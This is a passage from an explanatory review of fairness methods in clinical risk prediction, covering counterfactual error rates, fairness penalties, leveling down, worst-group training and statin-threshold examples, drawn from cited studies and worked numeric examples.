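The score identifies patients who need treatment equally well in both groups, but on the recorded outcomes it fails equalized odds and appears to work worse for group 1. A developer who tried to close the gap might adjust the score to flag more patients in group 1, which already gets all the treatment.

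Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, define error rates that avoid this problem. Let Y⁰ be the outcome a person would have without treatment. The counterfactual false positive and false negative rates for group a are

cFPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 0, A = a)

cFNR(a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y⁰ = 1, A = a)

Counterfactual equalized odds requires the cFPR and cFNR to be the same in every group. The example meets this requirement because both groups have a cFPR of 9.5% and a cFNR of 25%. The similarly named Stanford criterion is different because it changes the patient's race.

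Coston and colleagues prove that equal recorded error rates imply equal counterfactual ones only if several terms happen to cancel out, which there is usually no reason to expect. They also simulated 100,000 people with a treatment that cut risk by 90% and reached 71% of one group and 40% of the other. The score they tested began with identical counterfactual error rates in both groups. Equalizing the recorded rates with a standard post-processing method created a gap that disadvantaged the less-treated group. Among people who would have had the event untreated, the score fell short of 1 by an average of 0.50 in both groups before the correction, and by 0.58 in the more-treated group and 0.64 in the less-treated group afterward.

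Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, give an example about tutoring. Their score flags 80% of the students who fail and 10% of those who pass, in both a minority and a majority group. Before the school had the score, it tutored 60% of the minority students who needed help and 40% of the majority students who did. Let t be that share, and let e be the share of needy students for whom tutoring works. Needy students who pass thanks to a tutor count as passes, so the score flags only 10% of them. The share of needy students it catches is therefore

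0.8 − 0.7 × t × e

If tutoring always works, the score identifies 38% of needy minority students and 52% of needy majority students. If the school then assigned tutors by the score alone, fewer needy minority students would get a tutor than before. This happens whenever tutoring works for more than about half of them.

### Estimating what would have happened

For treated patients, nobody can observe Y⁰. Researchers have to infer it from similar patients who went untreated, which requires three assumptions:

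- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it.
- **Positivity.** Every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. For Y⁰ alone, a chance of going untreated is enough.
- **Consistency.** An untreated patient's recorded outcome is that patient's Y⁰, and one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome.

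The two basic ways to do the inference are weighting and regression. Weighting uses only untreated patients and counts each one more heavily the less likely they were to go untreated, so a patient who had a 25% chance of going untreated counts as four. Estimating those chances requires a good model of doctors' decisions. Regression requires a good model of the illness, which is fitted to the untreated patients and then used to predict what would happen to every patient without treatment.

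Coston and colleagues combine the two in a doubly robust estimator, which is right on average in large samples if either model is right. It starts with the regression's prediction for every patient, then corrects it using the weighted errors among the untreated. With μ the predicted risk without treatment, π the chance of treatment, and D equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for others, each patient contributes

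μ + (1 − D)/(1 − π) × (Y − μ)

Suppose the regression predicts a risk of 40% for a kind of patient whose true untreated risk is 60%, and a quarter of these patients go untreated. Treated patients contribute 0.4 each. Untreated patients contribute 2.8 if they have the event and −1.2 if they don't, which averages 1.2. The overall average is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.6, the true risk. If the regression had been right and the estimated chance of treatment wrong, the regression's errors would have averaged zero, and so would the correction. To estimate a group's cFNR, researchers add up the contributions of its unflagged patients and divide by the total for the whole group.

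Coston and colleagues applied this to over 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania. The "treatment" was an investigation, and the outcome was another call about the child within six months. They compared a model trained on all calls with one trained only on calls that led to no investigation. With half the calls flagged, the first model would have missed nearly half of the cases in which social workers later removed the child from home, while the second would have missed 27%. This comparison is useful because it does not depend on the estimated counterfactual outcomes, although removal is itself a decision by social workers. The first model had apparently learned to rate families as low-risk when investigations had been helping them. A clinical model trained on treated patients could likewise underestimate the risk for patients whom treatment helps.

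### Correcting a finished score

Mishler and colleagues developed a post-processing method for counterfactual equalized odds. It randomly switches some of a score's flags, with probabilities that depend on the person's group and original flag. The method sets these probabilities to minimize total error while keeping the gaps between groups within a set limit.

The method was tested on 5,278 defendants in Florida using COMPAS, a score for predicting reoffending. Treatment was defined as more than three days in jail after arrest, and gaps of up to 5 percentage points were allowed.

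| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| cFPR, Black defendants | 43% | 39% |
| cFPR, White defendants | 24% | 42% |
| cFNR, Black defendants | 30% | 36% |
| cFNR, White defendants | 53% | 41% |
| Overall error | 36% | 39% |

The method switched 9% of Black defendants' high-risk flags to low and 23% of White defendants' low-risk flags to high. Much of the improvement in fairness therefore came from adding false alarms for White defendants. If a hospital used this method, two patients with identical records could get different advice because of a random draw, which would be hard to justify to either of them.

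The method can also produce useless scores when one kind of error is much worse than the other, as is common in medicine. On the child-welfare data, once a missed case counted more than twice as much as a false alarm, the best solution was to flag every call. Flagging every call satisfies any version of equalized odds, but it doesn't help anyone decide which calls to prioritize.

### Fairness for intersecting groups

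"Fairness gerrymandering" occurs when a score has equal error rates for women and men, and for Black and White patients, but higher error rates for some combinations of sex and race. Suppose a score misses 40% of ill Black women and White men but 20% of ill Black men and White women. If the four groups have equal numbers of ill patients, the miss rate is 30% for each sex and each race.

Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested whether correcting models for each attribute separately also improves predictions for combinations of attributes. They predicted hospital admission for 160,016 emergency visits by adults and 22,222 visits to a children's hospital, all in Boston. In the adult data, the average calibration error across combinations of race, ethnicity and gender was 0.083 without correction.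 Correcting for the attributes separately reduced it to 0.074, and correcting for their combinations reduced it to 0.065. At the children's hospital, the figures were 0.111, 0.086 and 0.080. Average AUROCs stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected models'.

Most of the gain at the children's hospital, and half of it in the adult data, came without using combinations. The smallest groups may have gained nothing, because the calibration method ignored groups that made up less than 0.1% of the sample. The children's hospital had only 28 visits by American Indian or Alaska Native patients, or 0.13%, and splitting these by gender put at least one of the two groups below the cutoff. Lett and colleagues also used recorded admissions as the outcome, so their results reflect past decisions rather than what patients needed.

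### A Covid-19 score in use

*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022) applied counterfactual error rates to intersecting groups. The researchers studied a score that a large health system in the American Midwest had used to help decide which Covid-19 patients to transfer to a specialized hospital. The health system had trained the score on 1,469 adults, and the researchers tested it on 3,519 others from October 2020 to December 2021. The treatment was transfer, and the outcome was readmission or death within 30 days. The researchers counted patients with scores above 15%, roughly the top fifth, as flagged.

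The researchers divided the patients by age (under 55, or 55 and over) and race (White, Black or other), which gives six groups and 15 pairs. They summarized the 15 gaps in error rates by their average, maximum and variance. They estimated the error rates by weighting and put the doubly robust version in a supplement. Weighting keeps each rate between 0 and 100%, and they argue that doctors' decisions are usually easier to model than a disease.

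Some gaps will appear by chance, so the proposed "u-value" compares the real summary with those recalculated after repeatedly shuffling the group labels among the patients. It is the share of shuffles in which the real figure exceeds the shuffled one by more than a chosen tolerance, here 0.1. Only a low u-value counts as evidence that unfairness is within the tolerance, so a model can't pass merely because the sample was too small to reveal a problem.

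The average and maximum gaps had high u-values, so the test did not show that the score was fair on either measure. The score passed on the variance of the gaps, but this is weak evidence of fairness. For gaps between 0 and 1, a variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of 32 percentage points, so even a very unfair score could pass.

Most of the unfairness was between older and younger patients, with some differences by race within each age group. The age gap is hard to interpret because older patients were more likely to become severely ill, and error rates tend to differ between groups with different risks. The health system had built the score to predict intensive care, ventilation or death, so some of its apparent errors may come from evaluating it against readmission or death instead.

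The assumptions are also questionable here. Moving one patient could affect others by taking one of the last beds, which would violate consistency. The researchers excluded 19 patients because their very high chance of transfer was a problem for positivity. Even if the estimates are right, they describe who was at risk without a transfer, not who would have benefited from one. The study did not measure whether transfers improved patients' health.

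### When a group has too few patients

Black patients made up 14% of the sample, so there were probably about 250 in each age group. The cFNR depends on the far smaller number who were untreated, had the outcome and had no flag. The researchers could not calculate a confidence interval for younger Black patients' cFNR.

In a follow-up, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, rewrote a group's rate in terms of the overall rate:

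cFNR(a) = overall cFNR × (group's share of missed cases / group's share of all cases)

Here, a case is anyone who would have the event if untreated. If the score misses 40% of all cases, and a group accounts for 4% of cases but 6% of missed cases, the group's counterfactual false negative rate (cFNR) is 40% × 6/4 = 60%. Calculating the rate this way lets researchers estimate the shares with models fitted to all groups together.

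They applied this to 3,649 patients of the same health system in five racial and ethnic groups. The estimate for Black patients became much more precise, although it rested on only 11 recorded misses. For the about 55 American Indian and Alaska Native patients, the old method had estimated that the score missed 100% of cases. The new estimate was more plausible, but its confidence interval ran from 0 to 100%. The researchers also tried to use data from 8,449 other patients, but their procedure gave those data a weight of only 0.4%.

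The new formula also assumes that race does not help predict a patient's untreated risk once the model accounts for the other recorded characteristics. The lung cancer models that worsened when developers removed race suggest this assumption can be false. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates held up in simulations that violated it, but real violations could be larger or take other forms.

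### FairLogue and glaucoma surgery

*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, April 2026) released a software toolkit that includes a Python version of Wastvedt and colleagues' method. The paper demonstrates the toolkit on 3,880 glaucoma patients from All of Us, a US research program that recruits many people from underrepresented groups. A regression with 56 inputs predicted which patients would have glaucoma surgery within six months of diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.709. In that period, 18.7% of the patients had surgery.

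| Group in the test data | Patients | Surgeries caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 170 | 66% | 39% |
| Black men | 130 | 72% | 43% |
| White women | 238 | 78% | 28% |
| White men | 247 | 45% | 32% |

The gap in the share of surgeries the model caught was 8 percentage points by race and 17 by gender, but 33 between White women and White men. Comparing all men with all women hides how poorly the model does for White men, because the model does fairly well for Black men.

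The toolkit's counterfactual analysis then gave u-values near zero. Souligne and Subbian take this to mean that the gaps were consistent with chance, but they warn that the measure can approach zero when race and gender are only weakly related to the outcome.

The contrast does not show what happens to the gaps after accounting for treatment. Surgery was the outcome in this task, so there was no separate treatment to remove in a counterfactual. The analysis instead used a component that has no treatment variable and shuffles patients' race and gender labels.

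Chance also seems unlikely to explain the 33-point gap. If about 19% of each group had surgery, the test data included roughly 45 surgeries among White women and 46 among White men. The standard error of the difference would then be about 10 points, less than a third of the gap. The low u-values more likely arise because the component calculates error rates from outcomes that a model imputes from the other inputs, instead of from the recorded outcomes. A hospital that relied on the u-values alone could overlook a model that misses more than half of the surgeries among White men.

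### What doctors see and records omit

No amount of data can rule out unmeasured confounding. Suppose 100 flagged patients have identical records, and 60 would have the event if untreated. Doctors treat the 50 who look sickest, 40 of whom would have had the event without treatment. The other 50 have 20 events. Weighting counts each untreated patient twice, which gives an estimate of 40 events and 60 false alarms among the 100 patients, when the true number of false alarms is 40. The doubly robust estimator makes the same error because its regression is fitted to the same 50 untreated patients. If doctors recognize severe illness more reliably in one racial group than in another, the size of the error will differ between groups, which could make a fair score look unfair or hide a real disparity.

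Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, show how to avoid this assumption when there are records from before a treatment existed, which show the untreated risk directly. Their method puts limits on the share of people needing a treatment who received it. If 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50, at least 40 of the treated patients must have needed it, however the doctors chose. The limits are much wider when fewer people are at risk. If 60 would die untreated, anywhere from 10 to 50 of the treated patients could have needed it. Calculating the limits separately for each kind of patient narrows them.

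Byun and colleagues used this approach to study who received Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for Covid-19. They found a racial inequity that unrecorded factors could explain only if they were stronger than important recorded ones. The study examined doctors' decisions rather than a score's errors, but a hospital could use the same kind of records to test a score directly on patients from before the treatment was available. The hospital would have to assume that untreated risk had not changed since then, which is doubtful for Covid-19 because new variants and vaccination changed how dangerous an infection was.

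## Fairness penalties compared across twenty-five prediction tasks

Most of the studies so far tested a correction on one or two tasks, so their results could depend on the hospital, the outcome or the protected attribute. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl and colleagues tested one type of correction, the fairness penalty, on twenty-five tasks. With few exceptions, penalties for unequal error rates made predictions worse in every group, including groups for which the ordinary model already performed poorly.

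### The databases and tasks

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Protected attributes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospital records | 198,644 | Death in hospital; stay of seven days or more; readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 9 |
| Optum insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of seven days or more; readmission within 30 days | Sex, age | 4 |
| MIMIC-III, intensive care in Boston | 26,170 | Death in intensive care; death in hospital; intensive care for over three days; intensive care for over seven days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age | 12 |

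A task is one combination of database, outcome and attribute. The Optum data had no record of race. The twenty-five tasks share nine pairs of database and outcome and only three sets of patients, so they are not independent tests.

For Stanford and Optum, the researchers picked one admission per adult and made the prediction at admission. For MIMIC-III, they made it 24 hours after admission. The inputs were again mostly yes-or-no variables from the patient's record, but this time they also showed when something happened and whether a lab result was high or low. The Stanford models had 539,823 inputs, more than twice the number of patients.

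### Six penalties

All six penalties add a term λR to the average prediction error, and they differ in how they calculate R. The researchers combined three criteria (demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity) with two ways of comparing groups. For demographic parity, the penalty that matches whole distributions is

R = Σₖ MMD(scores in group k, scores of all patients)

and the penalty that matches averages is

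R = Σₖ (mean score in group k − mean score of all patients)²

Each sum runs over all groups, and a score is the logarithm of a patient's predicted risk. The equal opportunity versions use only patients who had the event. The equalized odds versions add a second sum for patients who did not.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far a group's distribution of scores is from the whole population's by comparing pairs of scores. Two equal scores have a similarity of 1, which falls toward 0 as the scores move apart. The calculation adds the average similarity of pairs within the group to the average within the population, then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one score from each. If the two distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the group's scores cluster somewhere else, the mixed pairs are less similar and the result is positive.

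Matching averages is simpler but can miss large differences between groups. Suppose every patient in one group has a predicted risk of 3%, while half of another group has a risk of 1% and the other half 9%. The average logarithm of the predicted risk is the same in both groups, so the penalty is zero, even though the average risk is 3% in the first group and 5% in the second.

The researchers tried ten values of λ from 0.001 to 10, each about 2.8 times the one before. With twenty-five tasks and six penalties, that makes 1,500 combinations. They left the size of each network and its other settings at the values that had worked best without a penalty. This may exaggerate how much the penalties reduce performance, since a penalized network might do better with different settings.

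### The readmission model without a penalty

The Stanford readmission model's predictions can score quite differently on two measures. Overprediction is the average predicted risk minus the observed readmission rate, in percentage points.

| Group | Patients | Readmitted | AUROC | Overprediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 29,460 | 5.4% | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Black | 7,813 | 5.8% | 0.66 | 0.74 |
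| Hispanic | 33,742 | 5.4% | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Other | 20,270 | 4.4% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| White | 107,359 | 4.9% | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The model ranked Black patients much less accurately than Asian patients, although its average error in predicted risk was nearly the same for both. Pfohl and colleagues describe the calibration errors as small, which is true in absolute terms. But readmission rates were only 5 to 6%, so predictions for Black and Asian patients were about an eighth too high.

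The AUROC for Black patients is also uncertain. The test set was a tenth of the data, so it contained about 780 Black patients, with about 45 readmissions among them. With so few readmissions, the standard error of the AUROC is roughly 0.045, almost as large as the gap in AUROC between Black and White patients. The paper's error bars are narrower because they show the variation between ten networks tested on the same patients.

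### What the penalties changed

As λ rose, the penalties for equalized odds and equal opportunity steadily lowered the AUROC in every group, with few exceptions. They also lowered the area under the precision-recall curve and increased the average prediction error. The adversarial heart-disease models, which also targeted equalized odds, had lower AUROCs in most groups, so the harm does not seem specific to one training method.

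Penalties for demographic parity had more varied effects, with some reducing accuracy as much as the other penalties did and others barely changing it. In the readmission model, a penalty with λ = 3.6 even raised the AUROC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69 and their precision-recall area from 0.15 to 0.17. The penalty may have kept the network from learning accidental patterns in the records of a small group. But the gain is based on the same 45 readmissions, and the researchers found it by searching many combinations, some of which would show a gain by chance.

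The equalized odds and equal opportunity penalties usually worsened calibration within each group, while the demographic parity penalty often changed it little. Any of the penalties could make the same predicted risk correspond to different actual outcome rates in different groups. When the researchers penalized differences by age in predictions of death, this mismatch occurred mainly in a few age groups.

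The AUROC within a group compares patients only with others in that group, such as Black patients with other Black patients, but a hospital that makes one list for follow-up calls ranks everyone together. The researchers therefore also measured, for each group, how often a model ranked patients who had the event above patients from other groups who did not. These figures mostly declined as λ rose. In some tasks, they moved closer together because one group's figure rose while others fell.

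Sometimes a penalty failed to reduce the violation it targeted. When the researchers penalized unequal opportunity by sex in the readmission model, the measured violation rose from 0.0056 without a penalty to 0.0069 at λ = 10. To calculate the violation, they measured the distance between each sex's predicted risks and everyone's among readmitted patients, then added the two distances. The starting value was only about half a percentage point, so there was little to correct. The penalty also compared logarithms of risk using MMD, while the evaluation compared the risks themselves using the earth mover's distance, so a network can improve on one measure and get slightly worse on the other.

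A large improvement in measured fairness can also be misleading. In the same model, the equal opportunity penalty for age reduced the violation of demographic parity from 0.041 to 0.001 but greatly lowered the AUROC in every age group. The network had probably moved toward predicting the same risk for every patient, which satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity.

Pfohl and colleagues note that setting a limit on the fairness violation, instead of penalizing it, might reduce accuracy less. They also compare each group with the whole population, which at Stanford was 54% White, so White patients appear close to the average partly because they make up most of the population. The researchers describe the harm as "nearly universal" to summarize a large set of graphs. They report general trends and notable exceptions, but not how many tasks got worse.

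### Why equal accuracy may be out of reach

If equalized odds holds at every threshold, all groups have the same AUROC. The readmission model could have achieved this by improving its predictions for Black patients or by making its predictions for everyone else worse. Both changes reduce the penalty equally. Which one happens depends on whether the available data allow better predictions for Black patients.

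Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, separate a group's average squared error into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + irreducible error

When the same model is trained on many different samples of patients, bias is the gap between its average prediction and the best possible prediction, and variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to the next. Irreducible error remains even for the best possible model, because the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Adding patients from a small group can reduce bias and variance but not irreducible error.

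Petersen and colleagues describe a study in which networks trained only on women's chest X-rays still detected collapsed lungs less accurately in women than in men. A shortage of women in the training data can't explain that gap. One possible reason is that breast tissue hides part of the chest in the image. In other tasks, a model may lack an input that matters more for one group, such as hormone levels for women. Outcomes may be harder to predict for older patients because they more often have several illnesses at once.

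When irreducible error differs between groups, equal accuracy is possible only if the model gets worse for the group that is easier to predict. Petersen and colleagues consider this particularly undesirable in health care. They recommend collecting better data as well as more of it, for example by measuring the missing input. The Stanford results do not show which part of the error was larger for Black patients, who made up 4% of the sample.

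### The objection to leveling down

Suppose a cancer screening model catches 90 of 100 cancers in one group and 70 of 100 in another, with the same false positive rate, and no better model is available for the second group. If a developer equalizes the detection rates at 70%, the model misses 20 more cancers in the first group and catches no more in the second. Philosophers call this leveling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many fairness methods level down because researchers define fairness simply as a smaller gap between groups.

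Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, cite G. A. Cohen and Larry Temkin, who defend equality despite such losses. They hold that justice requires equality in whatever people did not choose. This claim concerns what justice is, before it is weighed against other values. Someone can therefore accept it and still reject the equalized cancer model, because 20 missed cancers matter more than the gain in equality.

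Hertweck and colleagues offer a different defense of group comparisons. Theories of justice usually specify what each individual should receive, such as an equal share or enough to live on. No real system achieves this for everyone, and its failures may fall mostly on one group. Hertweck and colleagues would first check how close the system comes to giving individuals what they should have, then use a fairness criterion to check for that pattern. This is a good reason to measure gaps between groups, but it does not justify closing them by any available means. The equalized cancer model does worse on the first check because more people with cancer go undiagnosed. Hertweck and colleagues themselves think it would seem unreasonable to impose a form of fairness that harms every group, especially if the groups reject it.

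Missing more cancers in the first group does nothing to improve service for the second. Patients in the second group do have a complaint, which a defender of equal error rates might also explain by saying that a hospital owes every group the same quality of service, whatever the total benefit.

The objection is weaker when a program has a fixed number of places. If a hospital can give 100 patients extra nursing care, a place that one group loses goes to someone in another group, so equalizing moves the benefit rather than eliminating it. Even then, the Stanford penalties would have given more of the 100 places to patients who did not need them, because the penalties made ranking worse within groups.

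Other theories of justice suggest different targets. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, with only forty units available. Equal shares of four would kill all ten, while unequal shares could save eight. Frankfurt concluded that what matters is whether people have enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose something similar for models, which they call minimum rate constraints. Instead of requiring equal rates, a developer sets a floor for every group a:

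P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) ≥ c

With c = 0.8, the cancer model would have to catch at least 80 of 100 cancers in the second group, and the developer would have no reason to make it catch fewer than 90 in the first.

A developer can often reach such a floor by lowering the threshold for the second group, but this produces more false positives. *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* recommends this approach when subgroup tests show that the model misses too many cases in a group, when follow-up has little risk and a large potential benefit, and when a person reviews the result. In bowel cancer screening with a stool test, for example, a specialist nurse checks whether a patient is fit for a colonoscopy. The approach suits screening better than decisions about risky treatment, because a lower threshold finds more cases without making the model better at telling ill people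 from healthy ones.

### Training for the worst-served group

Another theory, maximin, would make the worst-off group as well off as possible, whatever the gap. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested several ways of doing this for predictions. They used the three Stanford outcomes again, with 212,140 patients, and also predicted deaths in two intensive care databases. Their baseline was ordinary training on everyone's data together. They compared it with four alternatives:

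- training a separate model for each group
- sampling equal numbers from each group during training
- training many models and choosing the one that did best for its worst-served group
- distributionally robust optimization, which builds the same aim into training

The last method solves

minimize (the largest average error in any group)

The training algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's error is high, so training focuses on whichever group the network's predictions are currently worst for.

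The worst-off group can be hard to identify because a group's error depends partly on how common the outcome is. In the Stanford data, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. If a model gave all patients the average risk for their age group, the usual error measure would be about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger one. Plain worst-group training would therefore focus on older patients even if the model were equally informative about both groups. One of the five versions tested corrects for this by subtracting the part of the error that comes from how common the outcome is. Another uses each group's AUROC to set the weights.

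None of the methods consistently beat ordinary training. In predicting deaths at Stanford, the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.827. Equal sampling improved calibration for Black patients, lowering their average error from 0.0065 to 0.0030, and separate models improved calibration for the two youngest age groups. Choosing models by their worst group's AUROC raised the overall AUROC by 0.007 but not that of the worst-served group. Distributionally robust optimization slightly improved calibration for the oldest patients, but its age-based versions tended to worsen predictions for younger patients. For readmission, no method improved on ordinary training. In both intensive care databases, ordinary training was best for every group.

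These results suggest that the Stanford networks were already close to the best these methods could do with the available records. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting data on more patients from poorly served groups, or adding new inputs that make the outcome easier to predict. They tested large datasets and flexible networks, so the methods might still help with a small dataset or a simple model. The study could also have missed real gains in small groups. The Stanford test data included only about 40 deaths among Black patients, and the confidence interval for the AUROC in that group ran from 0.77 to 0.87.

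### Reweighting for postpartum depression

Some corrections have done better. In a study of postpartum depression that Huang and colleagues reviewed, the ordinary model was much less likely to identify Black women as at risk. The researchers corrected it by reweighting the training records. In the standard form of this method, the weight for a patient in group a with outcome y is

P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

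Suppose half the women in a dataset are Black and 10% of all women have a diagnosis of depression, but only a quarter of the diagnosed women are Black. Each diagnosed Black woman gets a weight of 0.05/0.025 = 2, and each other diagnosed woman gets 0.05/0.075 = 0.67. After weighting, depression is equally common in both groups.

| Prediction | Ratio of positive predictions, before | After | Gap in share of cases caught, before | After |
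|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postpartum depression | 0.31 | 0.79 | −19 points | 2 points |
| Use of mental health services | 0.45 | 0.85 | −11 points | −2 points |

The ratio is the rate of positive predictions among Black women divided by the rate among White women. A negative gap means the model identified a smaller share of cases among Black women than among White women. Reweighting worked better than deleting race from the inputs.

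This result probably differs from the Stanford ones because the recorded outcomes were less trustworthy. At the same predicted risk, Black women were in worse health than White women, which suggests that the records understated Black women's need for care. Making depression equally common in the training data may have moved the labels closer to the truth. A hospital death, by contrast, is unlikely to be missed in the way a diagnosis can be. But the figures in the table do not show whether the model found more Black women with depression or fewer White women, so leveling down remains possible.

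The benefit of more varied data was clearer in another study in the same review. Networks that identified burns in photographs were 83.4% accurate when trained on African patients and tested on White patients, and 87.5% accurate the other way around. A network trained on both sets of photographs was 99.5% accurate. This fits the advice of Petersen and colleagues, since the first two networks were each trained on only one of the two populations.

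### The corrections researchers use

Few published studies use fairness penalties. Of the 35 studies in the review by Gadhoumi and colleagues, three used a penalty or a similar term during training, and two used an adversary. More studies fitted or evaluated models separately by group (ten), resampled or reweighted the data (nine), or recalibrated the finished scores (seven). Five added the protected attribute to the inputs, four removed it, and three changed the outcome that the model predicted.

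Every study that changed the data or the training reported success. Many defined success as a smaller gap between groups, which a model can achieve by getting worse for everyone. This definition helps explain why their results seem to conflict with the Stanford experiments. None of the teams asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction in bias would matter in practice.

Evidence from actual use is even scarcer. None of these 35 corrections was used in a working clinic. Of the 12 studies that Huang and colleagues reviewed, one examined a model in routine use (the care-management software trained on cost), and two examined models that researchers had tested on new patients as they arrived. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that developers work with patient groups from the start and judge a model by the effects of the care it leads to. They add that it may sometimes be right not to use a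 model.

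## Equal error rates and statin prescribing

Fairness penalties lowered most measures of accuracy in the Stanford experiments. But a model affects patients only through the treatment they get, and a slightly lower AUROC may not change their treatment. Statins make a good test case because US guidelines specify the risk levels at which doctors should consider prescribing them.

### What a threshold says about benefit and harm

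A statin lowers the chance of a heart attack or stroke, but it can have side effects and usually means taking a pill every day for years. Suppose that treating someone who would otherwise have an event is worth 1 unit, and treating someone who would not have one costs h units. For a patient with risk p, the expected gain from treatment is p and the expected cost is (1 − p)h. At the best threshold t, the two are equal:

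t = (1 − t)h, so h = t/(1 − t)

Most studies of statins and fairness use a threshold of 7.5%, which makes h equal to 0.075/0.925, or 0.081. Using this threshold means accepting about twelve unnecessary prescriptions to reach one patient who would have had an event. The ratio is four to one at a threshold of 20% and 49 to one at 2%, the threshold UTICalc uses for catheters.

Net benefit applies this exchange rate to a whole group. If a doctor treats TP patients who would have had an event and FP who would not, out of N patients in total, then

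net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose 110 of 1,000 patients will have an event, and a model flags 80 of them along with 420 others. At a threshold of 7.5%, its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.420 × 0.081 = 0.046, which is as good as treating 46 of the 110 and nobody else. Treating all 1,000 patients would have a net benefit of 0.038, and treating none would have zero, so the model is worth using, though not by a wide margin.

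### Why equal error rates move the threshold

If treatment does as much good and as much harm in one group as in another, the best threshold on a patient's true risk is the same in both. If the model is also calibrated in each group, a score of 7.5% means a true risk of 7.5% for everyone, so one threshold on the score is best for all. Error rates can still differ a great deal. Take two groups of 1,000 patients and a calibrated score with only three values:

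| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 2% risk | 400 | 700 |
| Patients with a 10% risk | 400 | 250 |
| Patients with a 30% risk | 200 | 50 |
| Total events | 108 | 54 |
| Patients treated at a 7.5% threshold | 600 | 300 |
| Events among treated patients | 100 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 7.4% | 25.9% |
| False positive rate | 56.1% | 27.5% |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients | 59.5 | 18.9 |

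The doctor treats everyone with a risk of 10% or more and nobody with a risk of 2%, regardless of group. Yet the rule misses a much larger share of events in group 2, because more of that group's events happen to people at low risk.

To bring group 2's false negative rate down to 7.4%, the doctor would have to treat 500 of its patients with a 2% risk. This would reach 10 more people who would have had an event and 490 who would not. The group's net benefit would fall from 18.9 to −10.8, so its members would be better off if the doctor treated none of them. Alternatively, the doctor could raise group 1's false negative rate to 25.9% by withholding statins from half of its patients with a 10% risk. This would lower group 1's net benefit to 54.1 without helping group 2. The false positive rates would still differ, at 35.9% for group 1 and 27.5% for group 2, so this would not achieve equalized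 odds.

A fairness penalty has the same effect, but it is harder to see. The threshold stays at 7.5%, but the penalty changes the scores during training, so a score of 7.5% no longer corresponds to a true risk of 7.5%.

### Recalibration and equalized odds at guideline thresholds

Foryciarz and colleagues (2022) measured the size of this shift. They combined data from six long-running US studies of heart disease, covering 25,619 people aged 40 to 79, and predicted ten-year cardiovascular risk from body mass index and the inputs of the Pooled Cohort Equations. They compared groups defined by sex and by whether a person was Black. The guidelines of the time recommended considering a statin when ten-year risk was above 7.5% and a high-intensity statin when it was above 20%.

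They started with an ordinary regression and changed it in two ways. For recalibration by group, they took the regression's scores for people held out of training and fitted a curve for each group that converts a score into the observed frequency of events. For example, if Black women with a score of 10% had events 8% of the time, their new score would be 8%. For equalized odds, they retrained the regression with a penalty on differences in error rates between groups at the two thresholds.

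| Model | Actual risk at a score of 7.5% | Actual risk at a score of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| Recalibrated by group | 7.6% | 20.0% |
| Equalized odds | 4.2% | 43.6% |

With the equalized odds model, doctors following the guidelines would start statins at an actual risk of about 4% but wait until about 44% before choosing a high-intensity one. The second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval of 33% to 54%, but even the lower end is well above the guidelines' 20% threshold. The AUROC barely changed, at 0.822 compared with 0.827 for the ordinary model, and at the 7.5% threshold the correction reduced the standard deviation of false positive rates between groups from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. A developer who looked only at AUROC and error rates would therefore have thought the correction did almost no harm.

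Recalibration made error rates less equal across groups. At the 7.5% threshold, it brought scores closer to actual risks in every group, but the standard deviation of false negative rates across groups rose from 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points.

Recalibration was less successful at the higher threshold. The overall figure was 20.0%, but the result was worse for Black men, whose actual risk at a score of 20% went from 16.7% before recalibration to 27.1% after it. The recalibration data covered only 2,562 people in four groups, few of them at high risk, and the confidence interval for the 27.1% figure is 19% to 40%. A hospital with a small group of patients may do better to leave a reasonably calibrated model unchanged.

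### Net benefit in 5.8 million insurance records

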